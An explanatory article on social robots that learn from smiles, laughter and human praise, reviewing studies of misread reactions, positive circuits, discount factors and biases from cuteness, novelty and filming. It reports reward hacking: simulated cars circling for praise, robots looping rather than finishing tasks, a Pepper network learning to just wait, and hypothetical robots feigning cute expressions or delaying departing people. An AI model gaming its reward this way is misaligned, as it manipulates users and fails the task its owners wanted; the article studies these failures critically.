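The way a smile develops over time may be more useful. Hoque and colleagues took 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from students struggling with the form and 14 from students watching a video of a laughing baby. Ten people judged the clips and recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best classifier labelled 92% of the clips correctly, including every frustrated smile, mostly from how the smile's intensity changed. The result is promising, but the sample was tiny, and some students supplied more than one clip, so the classifier could have been trained and tested on clips of the same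 person. It may also have learned the difference between filling in a form and watching a video.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the delighted smiles had an average intensity of 76 and the frustrated ones 47. If reward were proportional to intensity, the frustrating form would receive about 60% as much reward per moment of smiling as the funny video, even though the form should receive a penalty.

Laughter is ambiguous in the same way. In a pilot for the experiment, many participants felt awkward when they first had to speak to the camera, and some laughed out of embarrassment. Hoque and colleagues added a second question to let people settle down, and discarded the answers to the first. A robot meeting someone new has no such warm-up, and if its reward function counts all laughter as approval, it will be rewarded for making the person uncomfortable.

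### Laughing at a robot's mistakes

People also smile and laugh when robots fail. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) describes a study by Mirnig and colleagues in which an operator secretly controlled the robot. Most participants who interacted with a faulty robot reacted noticeably, for example by laughing, looking back and forth between the robot and the task, or looking annoyed. In Maia Stiber's experiment with a robot that unpacked groceries, participants most often reacted to errors by smiling, talking and looking away, but no two reacted to the same error in the same way.

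Rewarding a robot for smiles can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a robot earns one point per smile, and people smile at 20% of its successful deliveries and 50% of its fumbled ones. A fumble then earns 0.5 points on average and a success 0.2, so training favours fumbling. To reverse that, the designer would have to add more than 0.3 points for each success, which requires a way to detect success without relying on smiles.

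The laughter may well be sincere, but someone can enjoy watching a robot drop a sock and still want the laundry sorted. Laughter measures entertainment, which would be close to the intended objective for a robot clown but is not the service a laundry robot's owner wanted.

Engineers have also used these reactions as evidence of failure. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a robot arm that monitors the user's face and speech for reactions to errors. If facial movements suggest such a reaction for more than half of a four-second window, the system checks whether the arm was moving at the time or had moved in the previous three seconds. If so, the arm pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user says that nothing is wrong, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive.

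Fourteen people built a bench and packed boxes with this arm, which monitored their reactions, and 14 others worked with an arm that waited for them to report its errors. The arm that monitored reactions detected errors sooner, and its users rated it a better teammate. A robot trained to treat smiling as a reward would count a smile in its favor, even one that might make this arm stop and ask a question.

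*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes earlier work by Trung and colleagues in which a small humanoid robot, Nao, guided people through building with Lego. Automatically detecting errors from users' reactions worked less well when the robot broke a social norm or met unfamiliar users. Some users didn't regard the planned breaches as errors. A calm face can therefore mean that the robot did well, that the person didn't notice a mistake, or that they noticed and didn't mind.

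### Frowns that do not mean dissatisfaction

Negative expressions can mislead too. Kingsford's tearful actor and shouting comedian may not feel what they show. His example of a person exercising hard is more difficult, because the discomfort in their face and voice is real. Some people would still describe the workout as enjoyable, and penalizing their discomfort would be a mistake. Others would call it unpleasant but worthwhile. Kingsford thought a penalty might be strictly correct for them, provided that later benefits outweigh it in the total. If a robot coach counted only the discomfort, it would learn to end every session early.

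People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, as Barrett and colleagues point out. Penalising a tutor for scowls would push it towards easier problems, even if the pupil was absorbed in a hard one. People sometimes hide enjoyment too. Hoque and colleagues imagine someone at a memorial service who finds a colleague's joke hilarious but keeps a straight face.

### Matching a reaction to its cause

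Even a sincere, correctly interpreted reaction is useless for learning if the system connects it to the wrong event. People often react late, as some of the joke robot's listeners did, but they can also react early. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a jar of nuts towards the box for office supplies may frown before the arm lets go. If the system assigns each frown to the last completed action, it will penalize picking up the jar.

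Some errors have no clear starting point. Stiber and colleagues planned one in which the arm stopped for seven seconds between two boxes while holding a pair of earbuds. An observer might think at first that the arm was being careful, and by the end that it was broken. The researchers expected some participants not to see the pause as an error.

A wider time window catches more of these reactions. In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) recorded people playing the video game Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. To capture how players reacted when the partner visited their side of the screen, Candon included almost seven seconds of video before and after each visit. But during those seconds the players were also shooting, dodging and sometimes losing a life, and they could react to any of these events.

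Attribution is even harder when other people are present. Kingsford acknowledged that the Social Reward Function does not properly account for uninvolved people in the background. If two friends are talking while a robot clears the table, the robot may be rewarded when they laugh at each other's jokes. Stiber and colleagues' movement check would reject a laugh that came while the robot was still, but not one that came while it was carrying a plate. Their system handles such coincidences by asking the user, which takes some of the attention that learning from spontaneous reactions was meant to save.

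### What context adds

People also use context to interpret faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, viewers rated photographs of actors' faces both alone and with a description of the scene the actor was playing. The emotions viewers inferred changed with the description.

Candon and Vázquez give a kitchen example in *Context2*. Someone who smiles just after a robot hands them a spoon may be pleased with the help. If the robot has only been watching them, the same smile may mean they feel awkward. Software that knew what the robot had just done could treat the two smiles differently.

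Candon's Space Invaders study tested how much such information helps. Each of the 194 players in the final dataset played two games. In one, the partner came to help before clearing its own side of enemies, and in the other it came only after. Nobody told the players to cooperate or compete. Afterwards, 60% preferred the late helper, 26% preferred the early one and 14% had no preference.

Candon then trained four standard types of classifier to predict each player's preference. Some received only the player's answers to questions asked after each game. Others also received measurements of face and head movements, and still others received details of the game, the player's background and personality, or both. The scores are macro F1. Always predicting the late helper would score 0.25, and guessing randomly in proportion to the real answers would score about 0.33.

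| Classifier | Survey answers only | Plus reactions | Plus reactions and best choice of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Reactions improved three of the four classifiers, and adding context then improved all four. The gains were modest, and the classifiers already had survey answers that included whether the player had liked the partner's behaviour. Candon did not report how well reactions and context would do without those answers, which a robot that learns only by watching would not have. The scores also come from the best of several versions of each classifier, which tends to make results look better than they are.

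In the random forest, the most informative measurements of players' reactions mainly reflected blinking, raised outer eyebrows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips. Smiling was not among them. The support vector machine did best with details of the game alone, and adding context about the players' background and personality lowered its score.

The history of an interaction is another kind of context that can affect reactions. Candon and colleagues assembled two sets of recordings, together called REACT, to study how reactions change over time. In one, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with a Nao robot. The robot used the same helping strategy in games three and four, yet players' faces moved significantly less during its last visit in game four than during its first in game three. Reactions were weaker again in games five and six, but the robot helped only once in each of those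 games, at the end, which may have been less striking.

In the other set, a tabletop robot called Shutter joked with 40 people and posed them for six photographs. Their expressiveness declined slightly over the session, though this trend explained little of the variation. It tended to rise during the four robot actions before each photograph. Both analyses added up all facial movement, so they measured how expressive people were, not how pleased they were.

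If reactions do fade, a robot that scores them all by the same rule will undervalue whatever it tries late in a session. A joke told in the first minute could outscore a better one told in the thirtieth. Comparing each reaction with how expressive the person has recently been would reduce that error. But it could also hide a real decline in satisfaction, because a person's reactions may fade in the same way whether they are losing interest in the robot or getting used to it.

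## Adding up reactions over time

Even if a robot could tell what every smile meant and which action had caused it, its designer would still have to choose a rule for adding the smiles up, and some rules favour behaviour that nobody wanted. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people trained simple programs by pressing one key for good and another for bad. Software can't mistake one key for the other, so most of what goes wrong in these experiments comes from how the program uses the feedback.

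### Learning to predict praise

Many of these experiments used TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", which the computer scientists Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) explains how it works. A person watches the program act and presses a key to approve or disapprove. People need time to react, so TAMER spreads each press over the program's recent actions, according to how likely the person was to be responding to each one. A model then learns to predict the feedback for any action in any situation. If a press gives an action a score of 1 and the model had predicted 0.4, the model raises its prediction by a fraction of the difference. The program picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

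TAMER's discount factor is 0, so it ignores all feedback after the current action. This works if the trainer has thought ahead. Someone who praises a step towards the door knows that the door is the goal, and the program only has to repeat the steps that earned praise. In Li and colleagues' Mario experiment, a program that one of the researchers trained with TAMER scored 120 points within 12 games, while a standard algorithm had needed about 500 games to reach a similar score.

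The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every step, and the program never learns what the steps are for. A discount factor near 1 would let the program look ahead on its own, as most reinforcement learning programs do. But Knox and Stone noticed that researchers who trained programs with human feedback had nearly always chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or 0.75, whereas 0.9 or more is normal for a hand-written reward. Knox and Stone traced this pattern, which no one had explained, to a habit of the trainers.

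### More praise than blame

Knox and Stone went back to two earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught a program to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave more praise than blame.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found the same habit in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, where 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. On average, 69.8% of a person's feedback was positive. Most people already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly, which contradicted the researchers' initial assumption that praise had built up as Sophie improved.

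Some participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped giving negative feedback because it had no visible effect. Either way, much of the praise did not mean that people thought the last action was good. People may also judge a cute robot less harshly.

### Positive circuits

A small surplus of praise can outweigh the reward for finishing a task. Suppose a robot can hand over a cup for a single reward of 1, which ends the task. It can also keep stepping towards the person and back again. The person gives 1 for each step forward and −0.6 for each step back, an average of 0.2 a step. Treating every step as worth that average, the return from going back and forth forever is

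0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

This is more than 1 whenever 1 − γ is less than 0.2, so the loop beats handing over the cup at any discount factor above 0.8. The threshold is the same if the robot must first take two steps that earn 0.2 each, because the loop begins with the same two rewards:

| Discount factor | Loop forever | Two steps, then the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
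| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 20.00 | 1.38 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the second route is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.19. Although the person has praised every good step and criticised every bad one, the robot gets the most reward by never delivering the cup.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*. A bigger reward for finishing can outweigh the loop only if future rewards are discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the cup would have to exceed 20, and at 1 no finite reward is enough, because the loop's return is infinite. The trainer could instead criticise each backward step at least as strongly as they praise each forward one, but Knox and Stone suspect that this would feel very unnatural.

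### When a constant bonus changes behaviour

A general tendency to praise has much the same effect as adding a constant to every reward. This can do harm only if the system can change how long it keeps receiving rewards.

If a robot always tells exactly ten jokes, adding 0.2 to the reward for each joke raises every possible total by 2, so the best choice of jokes stays the same. But suppose a delivery robot loses 0.1 for each step it takes and gains 1 on arrival. Without discounting, a three-step route earns 0.7 and a ten-step route earns 0. Adding 0.2 to every step raises the short route to 1.3 and the long one to 2.0, so the robot should now take the longer route.

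The "presence" reward in Kingsford's Social Reward Function could have this effect. If every step gave the +0.027 that Kingsford's clips averaged, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the rewards from a person staying indefinitely and reacting in ordinary ways would add up to 2.7, about three times the score of the highest-scoring clip. The bonus does no harm in a laboratory session of fixed length as long as the person stays in view, but in a home it rewards the robot for delaying someone who wants to leave.

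A negative constant has the opposite effect. The clips that people labelled neutral averaged −0.087, so a robot that met only such scenes would get the most total reward by ending each conversation immediately. The same robot can make both errors, prolonging lively conversations and ending quiet ones too early.

### What happened at different discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on the hill-climbing car. They had another algorithm maximise the praise predicted by each of the 19 earlier trainers' feedback models, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At a factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. They watched five of the cars trained at 1, and all five went round in circles. Every model predicted more praise per attempt at 1 than at 0, so the cars were collecting more reward while failing at the task.

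Those trainers had trained a program that ignored the future, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. So Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors and could adjust their feedback to how it responded. After exclusions, 42 people remained.

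The robots again did worse as the discount factor rose. Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than any robot that did. Some trainers adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more blame than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. But adapting was hard, and 35 of the 42 trainers created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave mostly blame.

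These tasks were *episodic*, so praise after the goal didn't count. Knox and Stone then ran the maze as a *continuing* task. The robot still went back to the start after reaching the water, but any praise it received afterwards now counted in favour of the moves that had led there. With 107 trainers, robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 succeeded at similar rates, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success.

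Looking ahead also had a benefit. Knox and Stone blocked the route near its end for the robots that had learned it. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 still found the water. One robot did at 1, one at 0.9, and none at lower values. Many of the robots at 0.99 had apparently learned where the water was, as well as which way to turn at each square.

This success depended on the maze being small. The algorithm could update its estimate for every square about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a home. Knox and Stone therefore tried an algorithm that mainly updates squares near the robot, as many practical methods do. The typical robot then took 250 moves to first reach the water, up from 70. Knox and Stone think praise made familiar squares look valuable while distant ones stayed at zero, so the robot kept to squares it had already visited.

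In a further experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. Here too the continuing version with the thorough algorithm did best. But in the episodic version, a larger share of robots reached the water at least ten times with the weaker algorithm than with the thorough one. They suspect that the weaker algorithm was worse at finding the positive circuits. The pit also rules out the simple remedy of making all feedback negative so that no loop gains points. A robot that loses points at every step should end the task as fast as it can, and the quickest way is to fall into the pit.

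Knox and Stone recommend that a system learning from human feedback either ignore future feedback or treat its task as continuing. The second option is harder for a social robot than it was in the maze, where the trainer was still watching after the robot reached the water. When a companion robot helps someone finish a chore, the person may walk away, leaving nobody to smile at the robot. Finishing the chore then reduces the robot's reward, even if its training never formally ends.

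### Feedback as communication

The positive circuit, in which a robot goes round in circles to hear "good" again, may be a sign that the robot has misunderstood the person. Someone who says "good" after each forward step may mean only that the step was right, not that the robot should collect as much praise as it can.

The psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues argued for this view in a 2019 paper on how people use rewards and punishments to communicate when teaching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, cite it as evidence that trainers don't typically give feedback as an immediate reward for the learner to add up. The Sophie experiment also supports this view. Participants could click on an object to attach their feedback to it, and the instructions described this as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded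 the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. That made no sense as a reward for anything Sophie had done, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as a hint about what to pick up next. Sophie's algorithm, however, treated it as a reward for the current situation.

Shah and colleagues compare three things feedback might mean, and each calls for a different learning rule:

| What the feedback means | Rule that fits |
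|---|---|
| The immediate value of what just happened | Add it up over time, with discounting |
| Whether the action was the one the trainer wanted | Choose the action with the best predicted feedback, as TAMER does |
| Whether the action was better or worse than usual | Make praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely |

The last of these is the basis of COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans"), which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017. They had observed that people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. An improvement earns praise, and the same action earns less once it has become routine. This resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

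A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the return the robot can expect from taking action a in state s, and V is the return it can expect from that state if it behaves as usual. Suppose a robot hands over the cup a third of the time, for a return of 7, and stands still the rest of the time, for a return of 4. Its usual return is 5, so handing over the cup has an advantage of +2 and standing still has an advantage of −1. Once the robot always hands over the cup, its usual return is 7 and the advantage of handing it over falls to zero.

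A trainer who gives feedback this way will gradually fall silent as the robot improves. A robot that adds up praise would count this silence as a loss, and might go back to making mistakes to earn praise for correcting them. COACH treats silence as a sign that nothing needs to change. It also has some protection against positive circuits, because the average advantage of a robot's usual behaviour is zero, so a loop that has become a habit earns nothing on average.

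Whether people give feedback in this form is less certain. The eight Tetris trainers who mostly praised very weak programs don't fit the pattern well, since programs that played so badly can't have been improving much. Shah and colleagues therefore wanted an algorithm that would work under all three meanings. They showed that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it ignores the discount factor, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges in all three cases. They also ran simulations with trainers that were perfectly consistent, unlike real people. In these, TAMER did badly when the feedback was immediate reward and had difficulty when it was advantage, although MacGlashan's group had earlier found that TAMER performed well with advantage.

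Even right-or-wrong feedback can create a positive circuit if a robot adds it up. Shah and colleagues show that a robot maximising the sum of such feedback will copy the trainer's intended behaviour, but their argument assumes that correct actions keep earning reward forever. Suppose a goal three steps away ends the task, each correct step earns 1 and each wrong step earns 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Alternating a correct step with a wrong one forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the robot does better by looping even though the feedback is correct at every step.

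Assuming that people are teaching can also be a mistake. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used recordings of 60 people finding routes through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. In half of the experiment's conditions, people were asked only to earn points, and in the other half they were told that someone else would learn from their route. Two programs then guessed which tiles were safe, one assuming that people were teaching and the other that they were just trying to do well. The program that assumed teaching guessed less accurately than the other when people were not teaching, and no more accurately when they were.

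The study was about demonstrated routes, but the same risk applies to smiles, which people often give without meaning to teach. Someone laughing at a robot's joke is usually not telling it which joke to choose next. If the robot's purpose is to give people enjoyable moments, adding up the laughs may even be reasonable. The communication view is strongest for key presses and spoken praise, but a reaction-based reward relies mainly on signals for which that view is weaker.

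### The robot that learned to wait

A positive circuit keeps a robot collecting praise, but heavy penalties can teach it to do almost nothing. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) put a Pepper, a humanoid robot with a touch sensor added to its right hand, in places such as a cafeteria and a department reception. It could wait, look towards people, wave or offer a handshake. The reward was 1 for a completed handshake, -0.1 for a failed attempt and 0 for everything else. Over 14 days, the robot recorded 13,938 interactions.

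In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) reused these recordings with a different reward. One network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact and a smile would follow each action. A second network, which chose the robot's actions, earned 1 if all three predictions were correct, 0 if only some were, and −0.1 if none were. The researchers reasoned that people also prefer actions whose effects they can foresee.

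Three volunteers judged whether the chosen action was what a person would do in 560 recorded scenes that were new to the networks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new policy scored 0.968, the older, handshake-trained policy 0.949 and random choice 0.238. In a live test, people accepted 51% of the new policy's handshakes, 48% of the older policy's and 17% of those offered at random.

As Qureshi and colleagues define the reward, though, the robot earns the full 1 if the first network correctly predicts that there will be no smile, no eye contact and no handshake. The robot can therefore earn as much from a person who ignores it as from one who greets it warmly, if the network predicts each reaction correctly.

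Qureshi and colleagues trained five versions of the network, each with a different penalty for getting all three predictions wrong: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The version with a penalty of 0.1 behaved most acceptably. With high penalties, the network "hacked the reward function by simply taking the wait action" and rarely looked at people. Waving and offering a hand can change what people are doing, which makes their reactions harder to predict.

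The size of the penalty can change what the robot does, as an invented example shows. Suppose the network gets all three predictions right 70% of the time after a handshake offer and all three wrong 15% of the time. After waiting, it gets all three right 60% of the time and never all three wrong. With a penalty of 0.1, the handshake is worth 0.70 − 0.015 = 0.685 and waiting is worth 0.60, so the robot offers its hand. With a penalty of 1, the handshake is worth only 0.55, so the robot waits.

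The evidence for the waiting robot is fairly weak. The researchers trained these versions on the same earlier recordings and judged them on recorded scenes, so no one met a Pepper that waited instead of greeting them. They also don't report how often each version waited. But the mechanism doesn't depend on prediction. Because a silent robot rarely annoys anyone, a companion robot that loses points for every frown could learn to stay silent in the same way.

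The live test exposed another problem with judging each moment separately. Pepper had no memory beyond its last eight camera frames. If someone stayed where they were after shaking hands, Pepper offered its hand again, and people stopped responding within seconds. A second handshake can be wrong even when the first was right, so a robot whose reward treats both alike needs to remember the first.

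### Whether useful discomfort pays for itself

Kingsford's defence of penalising an exerciser's discomfort, that later benefits can outweigh it in the total, depends on the discount factor.

Suppose an exercise coach holds a session today and the person grimaces, which scores −0.5. Starting a week later, the person is more cheerful, which adds 0.05 a day for 30 days. Without discounting, the benefit totals 1.5, three times the size of the penalty. With one-day steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is still worth 1.21 today, so the coach should hold the session. At 0.9 it is worth 0.23 and at 0.7 only 0.014, so the coach should cancel it.

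If a robot chooses an action every minute and uses a discount factor of 0.99, a smile tomorrow counts for about one two-millionth of a smile now. Knox and Stone describe an earlier project that used the same discount factor with 5-millisecond steps, so a reward one second away lost 87% of its value.

The designer could raise the discount factor until distant benefits count. With one-minute steps, the factor must be about 0.99993 for a smile a week away to keep half its value. But at that factor, a loop that earns 0.2 a minute is worth about 2,900. A factor high enough to make hard exercise worthwhile therefore also makes every loop with a positive total reward far more valuable. A low factor reduces the value of these loops but also removes the reason to exercise. Treating the task as continuing avoids this choice in a small maze, but none of these studies tested it on benefits that take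 days to appear. Knox and Stone's longest maze sessions lasted about six minutes.

Even without discounting, the robot must be present when the benefit appears, and the person has to show it in a way the recogniser can detect. Someone who climbs the stairs more easily next month may not smile, or may smile at a neighbour. Even if they smile at the robot, the training has to credit an exercise session weeks earlier instead of whatever the robot did just before. Many people will also have given up the exercise by then, so the robot will see only their grimaces.

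Kingsford's claim is therefore arithmetically correct, but it probably doesn't hold for a robot that learns from facial expressions minute by minute. The same gap hides harms that appear only after months of pleasant use. Designers can avoid relying on later smiles by rewarding the benefit itself, as one Tega study did with children's progress in language. An exercise coach could be rewarded for measured fitness, though someone would still have to decide how much discomfort a gain in fitness justifies.

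## What inflates people's reactions to a robot

People can also smile at a robot or praise it for reasons unrelated to how well it behaves. They may react more warmly because it looks cute, because they have never met a robot before, or because they know a camera is recording them.

Something that inflates every reaction by the same amount acts as a constant bonus, which harms learning only if the robot can prolong the interaction. But it biases a comparison between two robots if only one of them receives it. A bonus harms learning directly when its size depends on what the robot does or when the robot does it.

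### A cute face

People tend to find large eyes and a large forehead cute in babies, animals and objects. Psychologists call this set of infant features the *baby schema*. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether the baby schema makes people more generous when teaching a robot.

A tablet attached to a MOVO, a robot with a mechanical arm, displayed one of two simple faces. The cute face had large eyes in the middle, and the plain one had smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen people watched the robot try to move a plush toy to a target. For each face, they saw four pre-recorded movements, two of them successful, and pressed one key to praise the robot and another to criticise it.

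Participants rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain face 2.79. The ratio of praise to criticism averaged 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one, which corresponds to about 73% and 63% praise. The robot failed half the time in both cases.

This result is only suggestive. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if cuteness had no effect, was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was also one-tailed, for an increase in praise only. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.12. The robot's gripper stopped working on the second day and worked again only for the last three participants, although Eggers and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the feedback from people who had the broken gripper.

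The order in which people saw the faces also mattered. Among people seeing their first robot, the cute face scored only 0.57 points higher for cuteness than the plain one. Among those seeing their second, the difference was 1.86 points. Much of the measured difference in cuteness may therefore come from the contrast between the two faces, which someone with only one robot at home would never see.

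If the effect on praise is real, a laboratory comparing two robots by people's feedback would favour the cuter one even if both behave equally well. A fixed face matters less for learning, because it should add praise to good and bad actions alike, though it could still worsen the looping that too much praise causes. A face on a screen is riskier because the robot can change its expression, and it might learn to widen its eyes after every mistake to get more praise.

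### Turning praise into criticism

Eggers and colleagues also tried to protect TAMER, which learns from key presses, from undeserved praise. Their version, stochastic TAMER, gives the trainer a score and lowers it when the trainer praises a poor action. If the score drops below a threshold, the program randomly changes some of the praise to criticism, and it changes more the longer the score stays low.

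They tested stochastic TAMER against the original in Wumpus World, a grid where the program had to reach a treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. When half of the feedback was positive, stochastic TAMER did better overall and achieved a positive return by its sixth attempt. When two-thirds was positive, the original's return never got above −18, while stochastic TAMER's was higher but still not above zero after ten attempts. With ideal feedback, the two programs performed identically.

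The main weakness is that the program identifies undeserved praise by checking the feedback against the game's own reward for each action. A designer who had such a reward could train the robot on it instead, and a companion robot has no such reward. Random changes can also turn deserved praise into criticism. The test was brief and did not use the feedback people gave the cute robot, so it can't show whether the method would correct for cuteness.

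### Shape and touch

A reward for touch would depend heavily on the robot's body. People may stroke a soft, furry robot more than a metal arm that behaves better, and a robot without hands could never get the handshake reward used to train Pepper, however sociable it was. People may also touch the same robot more in a children's ward than in a bank.

Kingsford believed touch should count in a robot's favour, all else being equal, but thought adding it to the Social Reward Function would probably require a specification for touch sensors and robot shape. Such a specification would make comparisons fairer but would exclude many of the designs researchers might want to compare. Kingsford gave no estimate of how much shape or scenario matters and called for more data. Shape is mainly a problem when comparing robots, but a single robot with a fixed body could still learn to position itself where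 people can hardly avoid touching it.

### When a robot stops being new

People are curious about a new robot, but their curiosity fades. In *Robots Tutoring Children*, Serholt and Barendregt (2016) followed 30 pupils aged 10 to 13 through three sessions with a Nao robot that taught map reading at a Swedish school. At the start of each session, the robot greeted the pupil and asked if they were ready. From the second session on, it also praised their earlier work.

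Serholt and Barendregt coded 225 reactions from video. Over the sessions, pupils responded to the robot's greeting with fewer looks, smiles, words and gestures, though none of these disappeared. Their responses to its question declined less. When the robot praised them a second time, they smiled and spoke somewhat less but looked at it and gestured about as often as before.

The trial had 43 pupils, but the analysis covers only those who completed at least three map sessions. If some of the others stopped because they were bored, the true decline was steeper. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) cites another school study in which children became more bored with robots after prolonged exposure.

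Fewer smiles did not necessarily mean worse tutoring. The pupils seemed increasingly keen to get on with the task, and Serholt and Barendregt did not consider this a bad thing, because too much socialising can get in the way of learning. A reward based on smiles would have penalised the robot for the drop in smiling.

Novelty distorts comparisons when people are more used to one robot than to another. It also distorts learning, in the same way as reactions that fade within a session. If the robot tests a cheerful greeting in the first week and a calm one in the third, the calm one may score lower because the novelty has worn off, even if people like both equally. A robot in a shopping centre could also learn to approach first-time visitors instead of regular ones, because first-time visitors smile more.

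People's politeness toward a robot may fade along with their curiosity. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot prompted people to get up and move during breaks. In the second session, fewer stood up immediately and fewer stayed active throughout the break. They may have lost interest once they realised the robot did not respond to what they did. The paper also suggests that they felt less need to be polite, since people are usually more polite to strangers.

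The robot's behaviour may cause some of the decline. Neerincx, Hindriks and colleagues studied 46 children aged 8 to 10, who had five sessions with a robot over two months. Using memories of earlier sessions to personalise the conversation kept children interested for longer and drew more positive social cues. A correction that removed all of the decline from the reward would therefore also hide the difference between a robot that remembers people and one that repeats itself.

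It is unclear how long the novelty effect lasts. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that few studies outside the laboratory follow the same people through repeated encounters, and that much of this work predates robots that use large language models to converse.

### People who know they are being watched

The museum visitors who trained the Mario program had faces that were easier for software to read when they thought their expressions counted. Li and colleagues also showed some visitors a leaderboard that ranked them against family or friends in the same room. The table shows how often the software could tell from a visitor's face which key they had pressed. Guessing would be right about half the time.

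| What visitors experienced | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Neither | 66% |
| Told that their faces counted | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face. When the simulated program learned from faces alone, it did only slightly better with the first three groups than with random feedback. With the last group it scored around 10, compared with about 20 when the positive and negative feedback was completely accurate. A designer who tested the system only on competitive people who knew their faces counted would overestimate how well it would learn from everyone else.

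Cameras can also make people less expressive. Some of the Swedish pupils stayed serious, apparently because they didn't want to look foolish on video while talking to a robot. Designers therefore can't correct for the effect of being filmed by subtracting a fixed amount from every smile.

Asking people whether they smiled out of politeness may not help either. Serholt and Barendregt describe experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people behaved politely towards computers but insisted they would never do so. One Swedish pupil told the robot, "I know you can't hear me, but I'm talking to you anyway."

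### Natural reactions and consent

Kingsford did not want participants to know that anyone was observing their reactions, because people who know they are being watched may react differently, deliberately or not. Kingsford also suggested a wider use for people who do not know they are acting as judges. An AI system's behaviour could come up in ordinary social contact, and the system would receive a large penalty if the people present looked displeased.

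Researchers usually settle for hiding the purpose of the recording. Cui and colleagues did this in the taxi experiment, but obtained consent beforehand and debriefed everyone afterwards. Hiding the purpose gives people less reason to perform for the robot, but they still know someone is filming them.

A company selling a home robot can't debrief its customers after every conversation. The European Union's AI Act also limits what it can do. It bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Where such systems are allowed, organisations must generally tell people when they are exposed to one. The Swedish tutor used sensors to estimate pupils' emotional states from their faces, so a commercial version would probably be illegal in EU schools today, although the Act exempts systems developed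 and used solely for scientific research.

In the EU, then, a lawful home robot would have to learn from people who know it reads their emotions. Kingsford's test would measure how people react when they don't know, which may be quite different. A more realistic test would use informed people who have lived with the robot for several weeks. They may have stopped thinking about the camera by then, but none of these studies tested that.

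Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a robot adapts to their reactions may manipulate it by changing their reactions, which could be harmful if the robot also works around others, for example in a busy hospital. But they also warn that a company could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages to infer their views on sensitive topics and make the messages more persuasive.

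### Returning a robot's smile

People often copy the expressions they see, which psychologists call *facial mimicry*. A robot that smiles may therefore get a smile back without doing anything useful.

Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, placed electrodes over students' smiling and frowning muscles to measure how they responded to a humanlike robot modelled on Albert Einstein. When students watched the robot on video, only those who found it relatively humanlike returned its smile. Students who sat facing it copied its expressions more consistently, even though a separate group who met it in person rated its creepiness at 6.76 on a scale from 1 to 9.

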